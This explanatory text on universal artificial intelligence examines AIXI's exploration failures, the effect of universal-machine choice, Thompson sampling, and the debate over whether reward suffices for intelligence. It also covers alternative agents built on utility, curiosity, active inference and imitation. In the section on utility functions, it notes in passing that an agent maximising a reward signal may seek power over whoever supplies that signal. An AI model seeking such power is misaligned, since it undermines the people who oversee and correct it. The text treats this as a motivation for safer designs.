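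In the lever example, if world A needs 6 bits and world B needs 2, AIXI gives A a probability of 1/17 and never tries R, so no later evidence corrects that probability. The theorem doesn't apply, because the agent would still lose 0.05 by testing R in world B, however long it waited.

If the agent looked further ahead as it grew older, the share of reward lost to a test would shrink towards zero and it would eventually try R. A fixed discount factor above 0.9375 would also be enough to make it try R. Hutter's theorem covers agents with a growing horizon that consider only ergodic, finite Markov decision processes. AIXI considers all computable environments, and no policy is self-optimising for that whole class.

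**No deterministic policy is strongly optimal.** Lattimore and Hutter proved this for the class of all deterministic computable environments and any computable discount function. Their proof uses the levers. If a policy were strongly optimal, its value in world B would have to approach 0.5. Pulling R three times in a row lowers the value by at least 0.135, so after some step $T$ the policy never does so.

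An altered world is identical to B, except that after step $T$ a third consecutive pull of R gives a reward of 1, as does every later pull of R. The policy never makes that third pull, so its value is at most 0.5, while pulling R continuously from any point after $T$ is worth 0.81. The gap never closes, which contradicts the assumption. To do well in B, the agent has to give up the long experiments it would need to do well in the altered world.

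The weak standard is easier to meet, because the agent can explore forever at longer and longer intervals. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that meets it this way when rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step. But no deterministic policy can meet it with the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which make the agent look ahead in proportion to its age, so that each thorough experiment takes up a fixed fraction of the agent's life so far. No computable deterministic policy can meet the standard under any discounting, because an environment can run the policy's program, predict its next action, and give a reward of 1 only for a different action.

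**AIXI stops exploring.** Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. His result holds for every universal prior, so unlike the lever example, it does not depend on an unlucky choice of weights. Leike gives the argument as follows.

1. Take a world with a safe action that always pays 0.5 and an exploratory action that leads into a corridor without rewards. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it. An agent that enters at step $t$ has a value of at most $1/t$.
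2. Suppose that AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, so at these entries the estimate would have to approach zero.
3. The true world always keeps at least its initial weight $w$, and in that world the safe action would secure 0.5. AIXI's estimate can therefore never fall below $w/2$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so AIXI must stop exploring at some step $t_0$.

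Another environment behaves identically until $t_0$ but then gives a reward of 1 for exploring. AIXI never collects this reward and stays 0.5 below the optimum permanently. Orseau named this the "good enough effect", in which the agent eventually settles for what it has because it expects another experiment to lose more reward than it gains.

### How much damage a bad universal machine can do

A difference of only four bits kept AIXI from pulling lever R. Leike and Hutter showed that an adversarial choice of universal Turing machine can make AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly.

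For any computable policy, called the dogma, we can construct an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the dogma, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. A prior that weights this punishing environment and the ordinary mixture in the ratio $1 : \varepsilon$ is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

While the agent follows the dogma, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change. A deviation is worth nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the dogma is "always pull L" and $\varepsilon$ is 1/4, trying R is worth at most 0.2. Pulling L is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries R. In general, AIXI with this prior follows the dogma as long as the expected value of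 doing so exceeds $\varepsilon$.

The dogma can be absurd. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogma that gets only every third bit right still averages 1/3 per bit, and AIXI would stick to it even though random guessing averages 1/2. The threat works because the agent values future reward, so with a horizon of one step, AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences.

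For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Their machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. Averaged over all scramblings, every action leads to the same distribution of percepts, so all policies have the same expected value. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on the rule for breaking ties.

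These results carry over to the intelligence measure. An AIXI built on one universal machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitably chosen machine.

Solomonoff's predictor does not have this problem. Changing its universal machine adds only a constant to the bound on its mistakes, because it observes the right answer whatever it predicted. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never receive the evidence that would correct a bad prior.

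Requiring that each machine can imitate some standard machine with a short program would not exclude bad machines such as the dogmatic one, which can imitate the ordinary machine with $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits, or two bits when $\varepsilon$ is 1/4. Requiring that the standard machine can also imitate each machine with a short program would limit how complicated the dogma could be, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how short a program they need to simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

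### Exploring enough, and what it costs

An agent can overcome its prior if it explores more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. *Thompson sampling* adds this exploration through random sampling. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover nearly all the discount weight. Then it draws again.

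If A has probability 1/17, the agent draws A about once in 17 rounds. In world A, its first pull of R then shows that the world is A. The chance that it has still not tried R after 50 rounds is about 5 per cent, while AIXI would never try it. In world B, once the agent has drawn A, it keeps pulling R for the whole round and receives nothing, although the first pull showed that the world was B. The round lasts 44 steps if the agent ignores the last 1 per cent of the discount weight.

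*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling's policy and the optimal value converges to zero. The result holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, and the environments may be random. This property is called asymptotic optimality "in mean", and it allows bad mistakes to continue forever as long as their probability at any given step shrinks to zero.

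Leike divides the environments the agent might draw into three groups. The first group has best policies that also work well in the true environment. The second predicts too much reward, which the agent discovers when it follows those environments' best policies. The third predicts too little. These environments may remain plausible while the agent follows their best policies, but they lose weight when it draws a better environment and receives more reward than they predicted. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing environments from the first group.

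The guarantee gives no rate of convergence, and early losses can be large. Leike and colleagues consider a machine with a safe lever that gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ other levers, one of which gives 1 while the rest give 0. For small $\varepsilon$, the Bayes-optimal agent chooses the safe lever, while Thompson sampling tries about $n/2$ levers before it finds the best one. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the Bayesian agent loses 1 unit of reward over the first 100 steps, compared with about 50 for Thompson sampling.

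*BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. When the agent expects to gain more information than a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, it ignores reward for one effective horizon and takes the actions it expects to learn most from. In the lever example, the agent lacks only 0.32 bits of information, which one pull of R would supply, so it explores once the threshold falls below that. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. It explores its environment more completely than Thompson sampling, including parts that would not be worth visiting for reward under any plausible hypothesis.

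**Traps.** Both methods can destroy the agent. Suppose again that the first pull of R in world B jams the machine for good. AIXI would pull R only if it gave A a probability above 1/2, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to pull it however unlikely A is. The two worlds look the same until someone pulls R, and an agent that never does so stays below the optimum forever if the world is A. If the world is B, the agent earns nothing after the pull, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal because every action is then equally bad.

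*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) generalizes this result. If rewards never settle permanently near their maximum, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable plan, including dangerous ones, in every kind of situation that recurs regularly. It will do so infinitely often, following the plan for any chosen number of steps. Otherwise it would fail to find the maximum reward in a world where repeating the plan enough times unlocks that reward forever.

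A guarantee about total reward requires an assumption that rules out traps. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. If one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which, its regret in one of the two cases grows by 1 at every step. Leike and colleagues therefore assume *recoverability*, which means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and optimally afterwards loses less and less value as $t$ grows. Under this assumption, and with a well-behaved discount function, Thompson sampling's regret per step converges to zero. The assumption is very strong when the discount factor is constant, because the agent must be able to recover from mistakes faster as time goes on.

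In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still recommended added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy for AIXI's failures. Leike regards asymptotic optimality as the only known standard that is neither trivial nor dependent on a prior. But it permits any amount of failure in any finite time, so he leaves open what a good standard would be.

In 2017 Aslanides and colleagues compared agents of this kind in small simulated grids. Until then theorists had studied AIXI's variants only in theory. An agent started in the top left corner and could move in four directions or stand still. It could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser looked exactly like an empty tile but gave 100 points with a fixed probability $\theta$.

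The best policy was to find the dispenser with the highest $\theta$ and stay there. If $\theta$ is 0.75, staying there earns an average of 75 points per step, while crossing an open ten-by-ten grid from corner to corner loses only 18 points in total, so most of the difference between agents should come from how they search. An agent on such a dispenser gets no reward a quarter of the time, so a single visit isn't enough to tell whether a tile is worth anything. Experiments like these can illustrate how the agents explore, but they cannot test asymptotic guarantees, because any behaviour over a finite period is consistent with them.

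### How far AIXI is from being computable

Hutter described AIXI as computable only in the limit, but Leike found that exact AIXI is in general harder to compute than that, because of ties between actions. AIXI may take either of two actions with exactly the same value, but increasingly accurate estimates may never show whether the values are equal or differ by a tiny amount.

An agent that accepts any action within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem. The following table gives the upper bounds Leike proved. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do in general.

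| Agent | Exactly optimal action | Action within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Computable in the limit | Computable |
| AIXI | Computable in the limit with a halting oracle | Computable in the limit |

An agent that doesn't know its environment is thus one level higher in each column of the table than one that does. Leike also constructed a version of BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal and computable in the limit, so an agent can achieve this optimality without being harder to compute than approximate AIXI.

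### The dispute over the measure

Legg and Hutter defend their preference for simple environments by pointing to human intelligence tests. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces these four numbers and continues with 58, but testers would mark that answer wrong. In their view, using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent, even when it leads to a bad result.

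Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying "Yes" earns the player each of the first twelve notes, so an intelligent player will say "Yes" to the thirteenth. Unknown to the player, the stranger shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. They hold that "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer, and that a measure of intelligence should reward such inferences on average.

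*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. The objection concerns the weighting of environments, which is central to the measure. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread a finite total weight equally over infinitely many environments, but this does not show that the weights should follow program length. Leike and Hutter's results show how much depends on the machine that determines that length.

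Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a test from the measure is not straightforward because it is computable only in the limit. *Universal Intelligence* compares the measure to the definition of a random sequence, which is also useful even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random.

With discounting, an agent can in principle also score well without a lasting ability to learn or adapt. Leike and Hutter point out that a table of AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps comes close to AIXI's score. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of it, even if the agent repeats a single action forever afterwards. Nobody could build this table for a rich environment, because it would need an entry for every history the agent could meet in those steps.

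Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe a continuum of machine intelligence from human-level AGI through artificial superintelligence, which they informally describe as more capable than large organisations of humans, to Universal AI. The measure gives the top of such a scale a formal meaning, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. To gauge the pace of progress along the scale, they use benchmark results and the growth of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, which they conservatively put at tenfold a year. Using the measure to rank the systems in between would first require choosing a universal machine, and in the lever example that choice was enough to reverse the order of two policies.

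## Reward as the statement of a goal, and foundations that do without it

The agents described so far receive their goal as a stream of rewards. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook mentioned earlier, claimed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives, the reward (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). Researchers call this claim the reward hypothesis.

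*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton also co-wrote, makes the different claim that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Someone could accept that every goal can be stated as a reward and still doubt that maximising that reward produces language or social skill.

### What a goal must be like to fit into a sum of rewards

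*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify every condition that a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, instead of answering the first claim with a yes or no. These conditions apply to a person's preferences between possible histories, and between lotteries that lead to different histories with given probabilities.

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

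- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when some function $u$ gives each history a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The conditions don't restrict how $u$ depends on the history, so for $u$ to be a sum of rewards, the preferences must also meet a condition about time.

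Write $x \cdot h$ for a history that begins with step $x$ and continues with $h$. If utility is a discounted sum of rewards, then

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma\, u(h)$$

It follows that for any two continuations $g$ and $h$,

$$u(x \cdot g) + \gamma\, u(h) = u(x \cdot h) + \gamma\, u(g)$$

Dividing both sides by $1+\gamma$ gives the expected utilities of two lotteries, so the person must be indifferent between them. Conversely, if the person is indifferent for every $x$, $g$ and $h$, then $u(x \cdot h) - \gamma\, u(h)$ has the same value for every continuation $h$, and we can call it the reward for the step $x$. Repeating this at each later step gives the discounted sum.

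Real goals can break these conditions. A factory supervisor might refuse to accept any added risk of a fatal accident, however small, for the sake of more output, which violates continuity. If a day's work gives a reward of 1, an idle day 0 and an accident $-1{,}000{,}000$, an agent that maximises expected reward will still work whenever the chance of an accident is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but does not remove it.

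A preference for variety violates the condition about time. Suppose someone wants to pull each of two levers, L and R, exactly once, in either order. The best second pull is then whichever lever they didn't pull first. In a sum of rewards, the first pull adds the same amount whatever follows, so it cannot change which second pull is better.

### Two rooms and two buttons

David Abel and others published a related example in 2021 about Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. An agent walks back and forth between two rooms and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. Its designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms, so "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" should both be optimal, while "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" should not.

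No Markov reward can achieve this. If "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" are both optimal, both buttons must share the highest action-value in the first room. The same is true in the second room. Any policy that chooses a best action in each room is optimal, so "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" are optimal too.

A reward that depends on the history avoids the problem. For example, the environment can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a different button from last time, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards of each desired policy add up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, because the first press gets 0 and every later press gets 1. Pressing the same button forever gives a total of 0. The best action in the second room now depends on what the agent did in the first, so a best action in one room can't be combined with just any best action in the other.

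We could also make this reward Markov again by adding the last button pressed to the state, which turns two states into four. The limit therefore depends on how the state is described, and it doesn't restrict AIXI, whose environments may respond to the entire history. Memory would not help the factory supervisor, though, because the objection there is to trading risk against output at any exchange rate.

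### The case for "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues need reward to express a wide range of goals. They note that a single number can combine several objectives with different weights, or represent a preference for or against risk. It can also come from a person's thumbs-up, which allows for goals that people recognise but cannot define.

The reply *Scalar reward is not enough* draws on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate number for each objective. Keeping the numbers separate can matter because a weighted average can rule out a balanced plan. Suppose three plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for speed and safety. Someone who wants a balance may prefer the third, but a weighted average never selects it, because one of the first two plans always gets at least 0.5 and the third always gets 0.4. A reward calculated from the finished plan,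 such as the lower of its two scores, would select the third. A single number is therefore enough here if the designer already knows how to combine the objectives.

The central premise is that an agent must acquire many abilities to succeed in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to see dirty dishes and may have to persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues argue that this premise explains why an ability exists, whereas a separate goal for each ability would only describe what the ability does. The premise also explains how the abilities come to work together.

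TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that it is repeated rather than supported with specific evidence. Part of the problem is that a suitable reward can induce any behaviour. An agent rewarded for each grammatical sentence will learn grammar, but this shows very little. Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and say they are making a stronger claim, that simple, practical rewards produce these abilities even though nobody designed the rewards to do so. They add that many different rewards would work, since a squirrel that maximised its survival time would also need to see, move and remember.

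Silver and colleagues' best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, though it received no separate reward for either. The same method produced different skills in chess. This is evidence for the stronger version, but they acknowledge that such environments are far narrower than the natural world.

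The premise also depends on the reward being hard to maximize without the abilities in question, so a rich environment isn't enough by itself. A robot that could keep the kitchen clean by locking the door would need very little social intelligence, and lever L gives a reward of 0.5 however clever the agent is.

Silver and colleagues then conjecture that an agent can acquire these abilities by trial and error. Unlike AIXI, the agents they consider have limited memory and must act in real time. Such an agent cannot store in advance everything it might need. Someone born in the Arctic must know about ice and polar bears, and someone born in Africa about savannah and lions, so each has to learn from experience. But a newborn gazelle has to flee before it has any experience of lions. Silver and colleagues concede that an agent cannot learn such knowledge within its lifetime, and leave it to evolution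 or the designer to supply it.

"Reward is enough" offers no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn, and acknowledges that learning fails in some artificial environments. The results on AIXI show that this is a serious qualification. Even with unlimited computation, an agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring too early, and one that explores enough may fall into a trap. These theorems don't refute the paper's conjecture, which is about what happens in practice, but they do show that it can't be established from reward maximisation alone.

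The success of current AI systems doesn't show what reward could have achieved without text prediction either. Silver and colleagues accepted that predicting text had brought great progress with language, but doubted that it would be enough for the full range of linguistic abilities, such as finding the words to calm a new dispute. Developers of frontier systems now train a model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning.

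The last step goes from particular abilities to general intelligence. Legg and Hutter measured general intelligence across all computable environments, whereas Silver and colleagues argue that one reward in one sufficiently rich environment could produce it. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander reads this argument as an induction from six abilities (knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation) to all others, and proposes the design of reinforcement learning agents as a missing case.

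Alexander also asks whether humans are reinforcement learning agents. If they were, the thesis would be trivially true. People can act as such agents by sitting in a room and choosing actions in response to rewards on a screen, but this doesn't make reinforcement learning the basis of their intelligence, just as being able to play chess doesn't make chess the basis of it. In ordinary life, the reward is much harder to identify. When someone touches a hot stove, the punishment might come when the finger is burned, when the signal reaches the brain, or after the brain has interpreted it.

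Alexander compares the framework to Newtonian physics, which predicted the results of many experiments before other experiments showed that it was only an approximation. More examples of abilities that reward can produce would make the thesis more plausible but would not rule out an exception.

Other critics reject the view of intelligence behind the thesis. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces this view to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory, and finds a large overlap with radical behaviourism. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. The others are its focus on modelling environments rather than agents, and its view of learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. A theory that comes from economics can still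 be true, so the more useful test is to see what remains of the universal agents without reward.

### AIXI with a utility function

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes the smallest change. It keeps AIXI's universal prior and its search for the best policy, but replaces the return with a utility function $u$ of the whole history:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\left[u(\text{history})\right] \qquad\qquad \pi^{*} := \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi,u}$$

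Percepts no longer need to contain a reward, because the agent can apply $u$ to its own actions and observations. Its designer can therefore specify the goal directly. This is partly for safety, since an agent that maximises a reward signal may have reason to seek power over whoever supplies the signal.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. If a button works only once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$ while never pressing it is worth 0, an agent always gains by waiting another step, just as Hutter's worker always gains by putting off the holiday. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* excludes such cases by requiring the utility function $u$ to be continuous, which means that as a history unfolds, the best and worst utilities still possible must converge on the same number. The button violates this condition because, however long the agent has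 waited, it can still get close to 1 by pressing later or 0 by never pressing.

For histories that never end, the same condition makes it possible to turn a utility function back into rewards. Let $m_t$ be the lowest utility still possible after $t$ steps. This number can only rise, and by continuity it converges to the utility of the whole history. Therefore

$$u(\text{history}) = m_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left(m_t - m_{t-1}\right)$$

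Each difference can serve as the reward for one step. For example, suppose a history has utility 1 if the agent pulls both levers within ten steps, and 0 otherwise. The equivalent reward is 1 at the step where the agent first meets this condition, and 0 at every other step. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the total reward never exceeds 1, which is the limit Legg and Hutter set for their environments.

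Mathematically, then, a continuous utility function adds little to undiscounted rewards that may depend on the history. The important difference is that a reward arrives from outside as part of the percept, while the agent calculates a utility from its own record of the history.

**Death or ignorance.** Utility functions also expose an ambiguity in ordinary AIXI. Some programs in its prior stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. The usual formula in effect treats it as a chance of death, since it counts no further reward from a program that has stopped.

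*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time, with probability one half, the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth $2 \times \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$.

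If the agent could not die, subtracting 3 from every reward would leave the best policy unchanged. But death still gives 0 after the subtraction, while the other rewards become −2 and −1, so the agent now does better by taking the action that may end its life.

The missing probability could also represent ignorance about what comes next. An agent might then assume the lowest possible reward, which in the original example is 1 at every step. Action 2 is now the better choice, because even its worst outcome gives as much reward as action 1.

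| Treatment of the missing probability | Action 1 forever | Action 2 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 0.67 |
| Death, with 3 subtracted from every reward | −2 | −0.33 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst reward | 1 | 1.33 |

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, death and the worst case have the same value, so the usual definition of AIXI doesn't have to distinguish them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, but it also acknowledges that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Anyone who gives AIXI a more general goal has to decide how the agent should value a future when some of its hypotheses predict nothing about it.

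**Rewards as a teaching aid.** Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, keep rewards but use them only to teach the agent which states of the world are valuable. In their experiment, a simple learning agent first received ordinary rewards together with "social" rewards, which reflected a danger that its ordinary rewards did not reflect. The agent stored the action-values it learned. After the social rewards stopped and the ordinary ones changed, it could keep avoiding the danger by adding the stored values to its reward at each step, so the calculation still maximises a sum.

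### Agents that seek information or preferred observations

A knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends only on what it finds out. Laurent Orseau, who proved that AIXI stops exploring, designed several agents of this kind. One values surprise, measured in bits as $-\log_2$ of the probability it had given to the percept. A percept with probability 1/2 gives 1 bit, and one the agent was certain of gives 0.

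With the two levers, the knowledge-seeking agent behaves well at first. If world A has probability 1/17, AIXI never tries R, but the knowledge-seeking agent pulls it at once, because it expects to gain 0.32 bits of information from R and none from L. It would do so however unlikely A was, as long as the agent was unsure which world it was in. After that pull it knows which world it is in, and has no preference between the levers even if one gives twice as much reward.

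Suppose there is also a lever N that gives 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss. Every pull of N gives a full bit of surprise, so the agent pulls N forever and never learns about R. Aslanides saw this behaviour in agents that stayed near a source of noise. An agent that valued what a percept teaches it about its environment would pull R once and ignore N, because a coin toss doesn't help to distinguish between A and B. The goal therefore still has to be stated correctly when there is no reward, because "surprise" and "information about the environment" sound similar but lead to different behaviour.

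Active inference, which grew out of Karl Friston's work in neuroscience, combines a desire for information with preferences. Its agent has a model of how hidden states of the world cause its observations. Its goal takes the form of a second probability distribution, in which the observations it prefers have a high probability. It chooses the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P_{\text{pref}}(o)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{information gained about hidden states}\right]$$

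The logarithm of the preferred probability acts as a reward, and the other term is a bonus for learning. Suppose the agent observes each lever's payment $r$ and assigns it a preferred probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so that the logarithm equals $r$ plus a constant. If A has probability 1/3 and the agent looks only one step ahead, L scores 0.5. R scores 0.97, of which 0.33 is the expected payment and 0.64 is for information, so the agent tries R.

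This agent tries R if A has a probability above about 1/8, compared with 1/2 for an agent that counts only the next reward. AIXI's threshold of 1/11 comes from the later reward that the information makes possible, whereas active inference values information directly. The balance in active inference also depends on the strength of the preferences. Doubling that strength would double the weight of payments and leave the information term unchanged, so someone still has to decide how much each should count.

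Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, likewise make external reward optional. They propose that an agent should maximise its "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour predictable. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops. An agent with this aim must keep finding new things it can learn. However, to train one they developed a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises interactivity, so a quantity that works like reward reappears inside the agent.

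### Agency as imitation

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) removes the maximisation as well. Children learn how to apologise and take turns largely by picking up patterns from other people, and Ortega argues that nobody has to express such patterns as a reward. Ortega's agent works out which pattern it is in and continues it.

Like AIXI, the agent starts from a universal prior over programs, but each program generates a complete interaction, including the actions. At each turn the agent draws a program at random according to its current weights and takes that program's next action. This resembles Thompson sampling, except that Thompson sampling pairs each possible environment with the policy that earns the most reward in it.

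The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose two programs have equal weight and make the same predictions about the world, but one chooses L with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent draws one of them and pulls L. If it treated this as evidence, the first program's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of another L from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the agent had learned nothing about the world. Under Ortega's rule, only the world's responses change the weights, so both programs stay at 0.5.

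This correction creates a difficulty, because an agent that learns nothing from its own actions must learn how to act from the actions of others, which it receives as observations. A teacher might write a list of questions and answers, leaving some answers for the agent to fill in. If the agent can tell in advance which answers it will have to supply, it could hypothesize that the teacher's rule applies only to the other answers. Nothing it has seen contradicts this hypothesis, so even if it predicted the teacher's answers perfectly, it would not know how to fill in its own.

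Ortega therefore uses a coin toss to choose whether the teacher or the agent answers each question, and the agent has to settle on its answer before it knows the result. The toss is independent of the correct answer, so the questions the teacher answers are a representative sample of those the agent must answer. Predicting the teacher is ordinary sequence prediction, for which Solomonoff's theory gives a limit on the total error. Because the coin is fair, the same limit applies to the agent's own answers.

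If the correct answers are deterministic, the expected number of wrong answers over the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \left(-\ln w\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the agent has to answer and $w$ is the prior weight of the program that describes the world. If $w$ is $2^{-20}$ and the coin is fair, the agent makes at most about 14 mistakes on average. If it has to answer nine questions in ten, the limit rises to about 125, because it sees fewer of the teacher's answers.

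Hutter's limit for AIXI with a 20-bit program was around a million mistakes. A badly chosen universal machine also does less harm here than it does to AIXI. It can increase the number of mistakes by making $w$ very small, but the teacher keeps giving answers whatever the agent believes.

The teacher's rule can be any computable one, and it can vary with the situation, so the agent might learn to apologise in one kind of situation and to obey a safety rule in another. The question might even describe a decision problem and its rewards, with the optimal plan as the correct answer. Maximising reward is then one of many patterns the agent can learn. The agent also doesn't need a discount factor. An action may be a single word or a long procedure, and what counts as one step depends on how the interaction is divided into turns.

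Ortega's guarantee covers only how closely the agent follows what the world would have written in its place. Ortega does not claim that the agent collects the most reward or that it is safe. If the teacher always pulls L in world A, a perfect imitator gets only half the available reward, as the teacher does. If nobody else ever pulls a lever, the agent has no pattern to continue. It may learn which world it is in by trying R, but knowing that R yields more reward gives it no reason to choose R unless its programs already connect higher reward with choice. Reward can define success at a task that nobody has yet performed, whereas demonstrations can do so only if their pattern extends to that task.

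The guarantee also fails if the agent can detect when its turn is coming, or if the choice of which answers to reveal depends on the answers themselves. Outside a designed experiment, a teacher might well demonstrate only the easy cases.

### What the models share

de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a way to make such comparisons precise. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine, whatever they are made of. They use it to describe an agent's architecture in three layers:

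- The **syntax** lists the agent's components and how they connect.
- The **knowledge** layer specifies what the agent can store and how it may change what it has stored.
- The **constraints** are laws that an implementation must obey to count as an example of the architecture.

They compare the layers to a car factory. The syntax specifies that the axle comes before the wheels. The knowledge layer covers whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts.

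The syntax of ordinary reinforcement learning has three components: a policy, an interaction with the environment and an update. The agent stores everything it has learned in a single set of parameters. Four constraints make this structure reinforcement learning: the parameters must represent expected future reward, updates must aim at values that satisfy the Bellman equation, the policy must follow those values, and the environment must be Markov. De los Riscos and colleagues say that without the first constraint, only a generic adaptive control loop would remain.

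AIXI also has a policy and an interaction with the environment, but it updates a history instead of a set of parameters. Its knowledge layer contains that history, a set of possible environments, a weight for each and the resulting mixture. It doesn't need the Markov constraint. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, it has a closed loop and must choose actions by their expected future reward.

De los Riscos and colleagues also describe schema-based learning, an architecture in which the agent builds many separate units of knowledge, called schemas. Some schemas assign a value to situations, while others perceive, predict or control movement. Reward is then one kind of knowledge among several, and the agent can change one schema without disturbing the rest.

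The framework is still at an early stage. It states AIXI's constraints in words but doesn't yet include them in the formal definition, and it leaves active inference for later work. It also has no theory yet of which properties carry over from one architecture to another. For now it gives us a useful vocabulary for comparing architectures, but we still have to make the comparisons ourselves. The table applies the same distinctions to the agents in this section.

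| Agent | What it learns about | How it chooses an action | Must percepts include a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Values or policies for states | Highest expected return | Yes |
| AIXI | Programs for the environment | Highest expected return | Yes |
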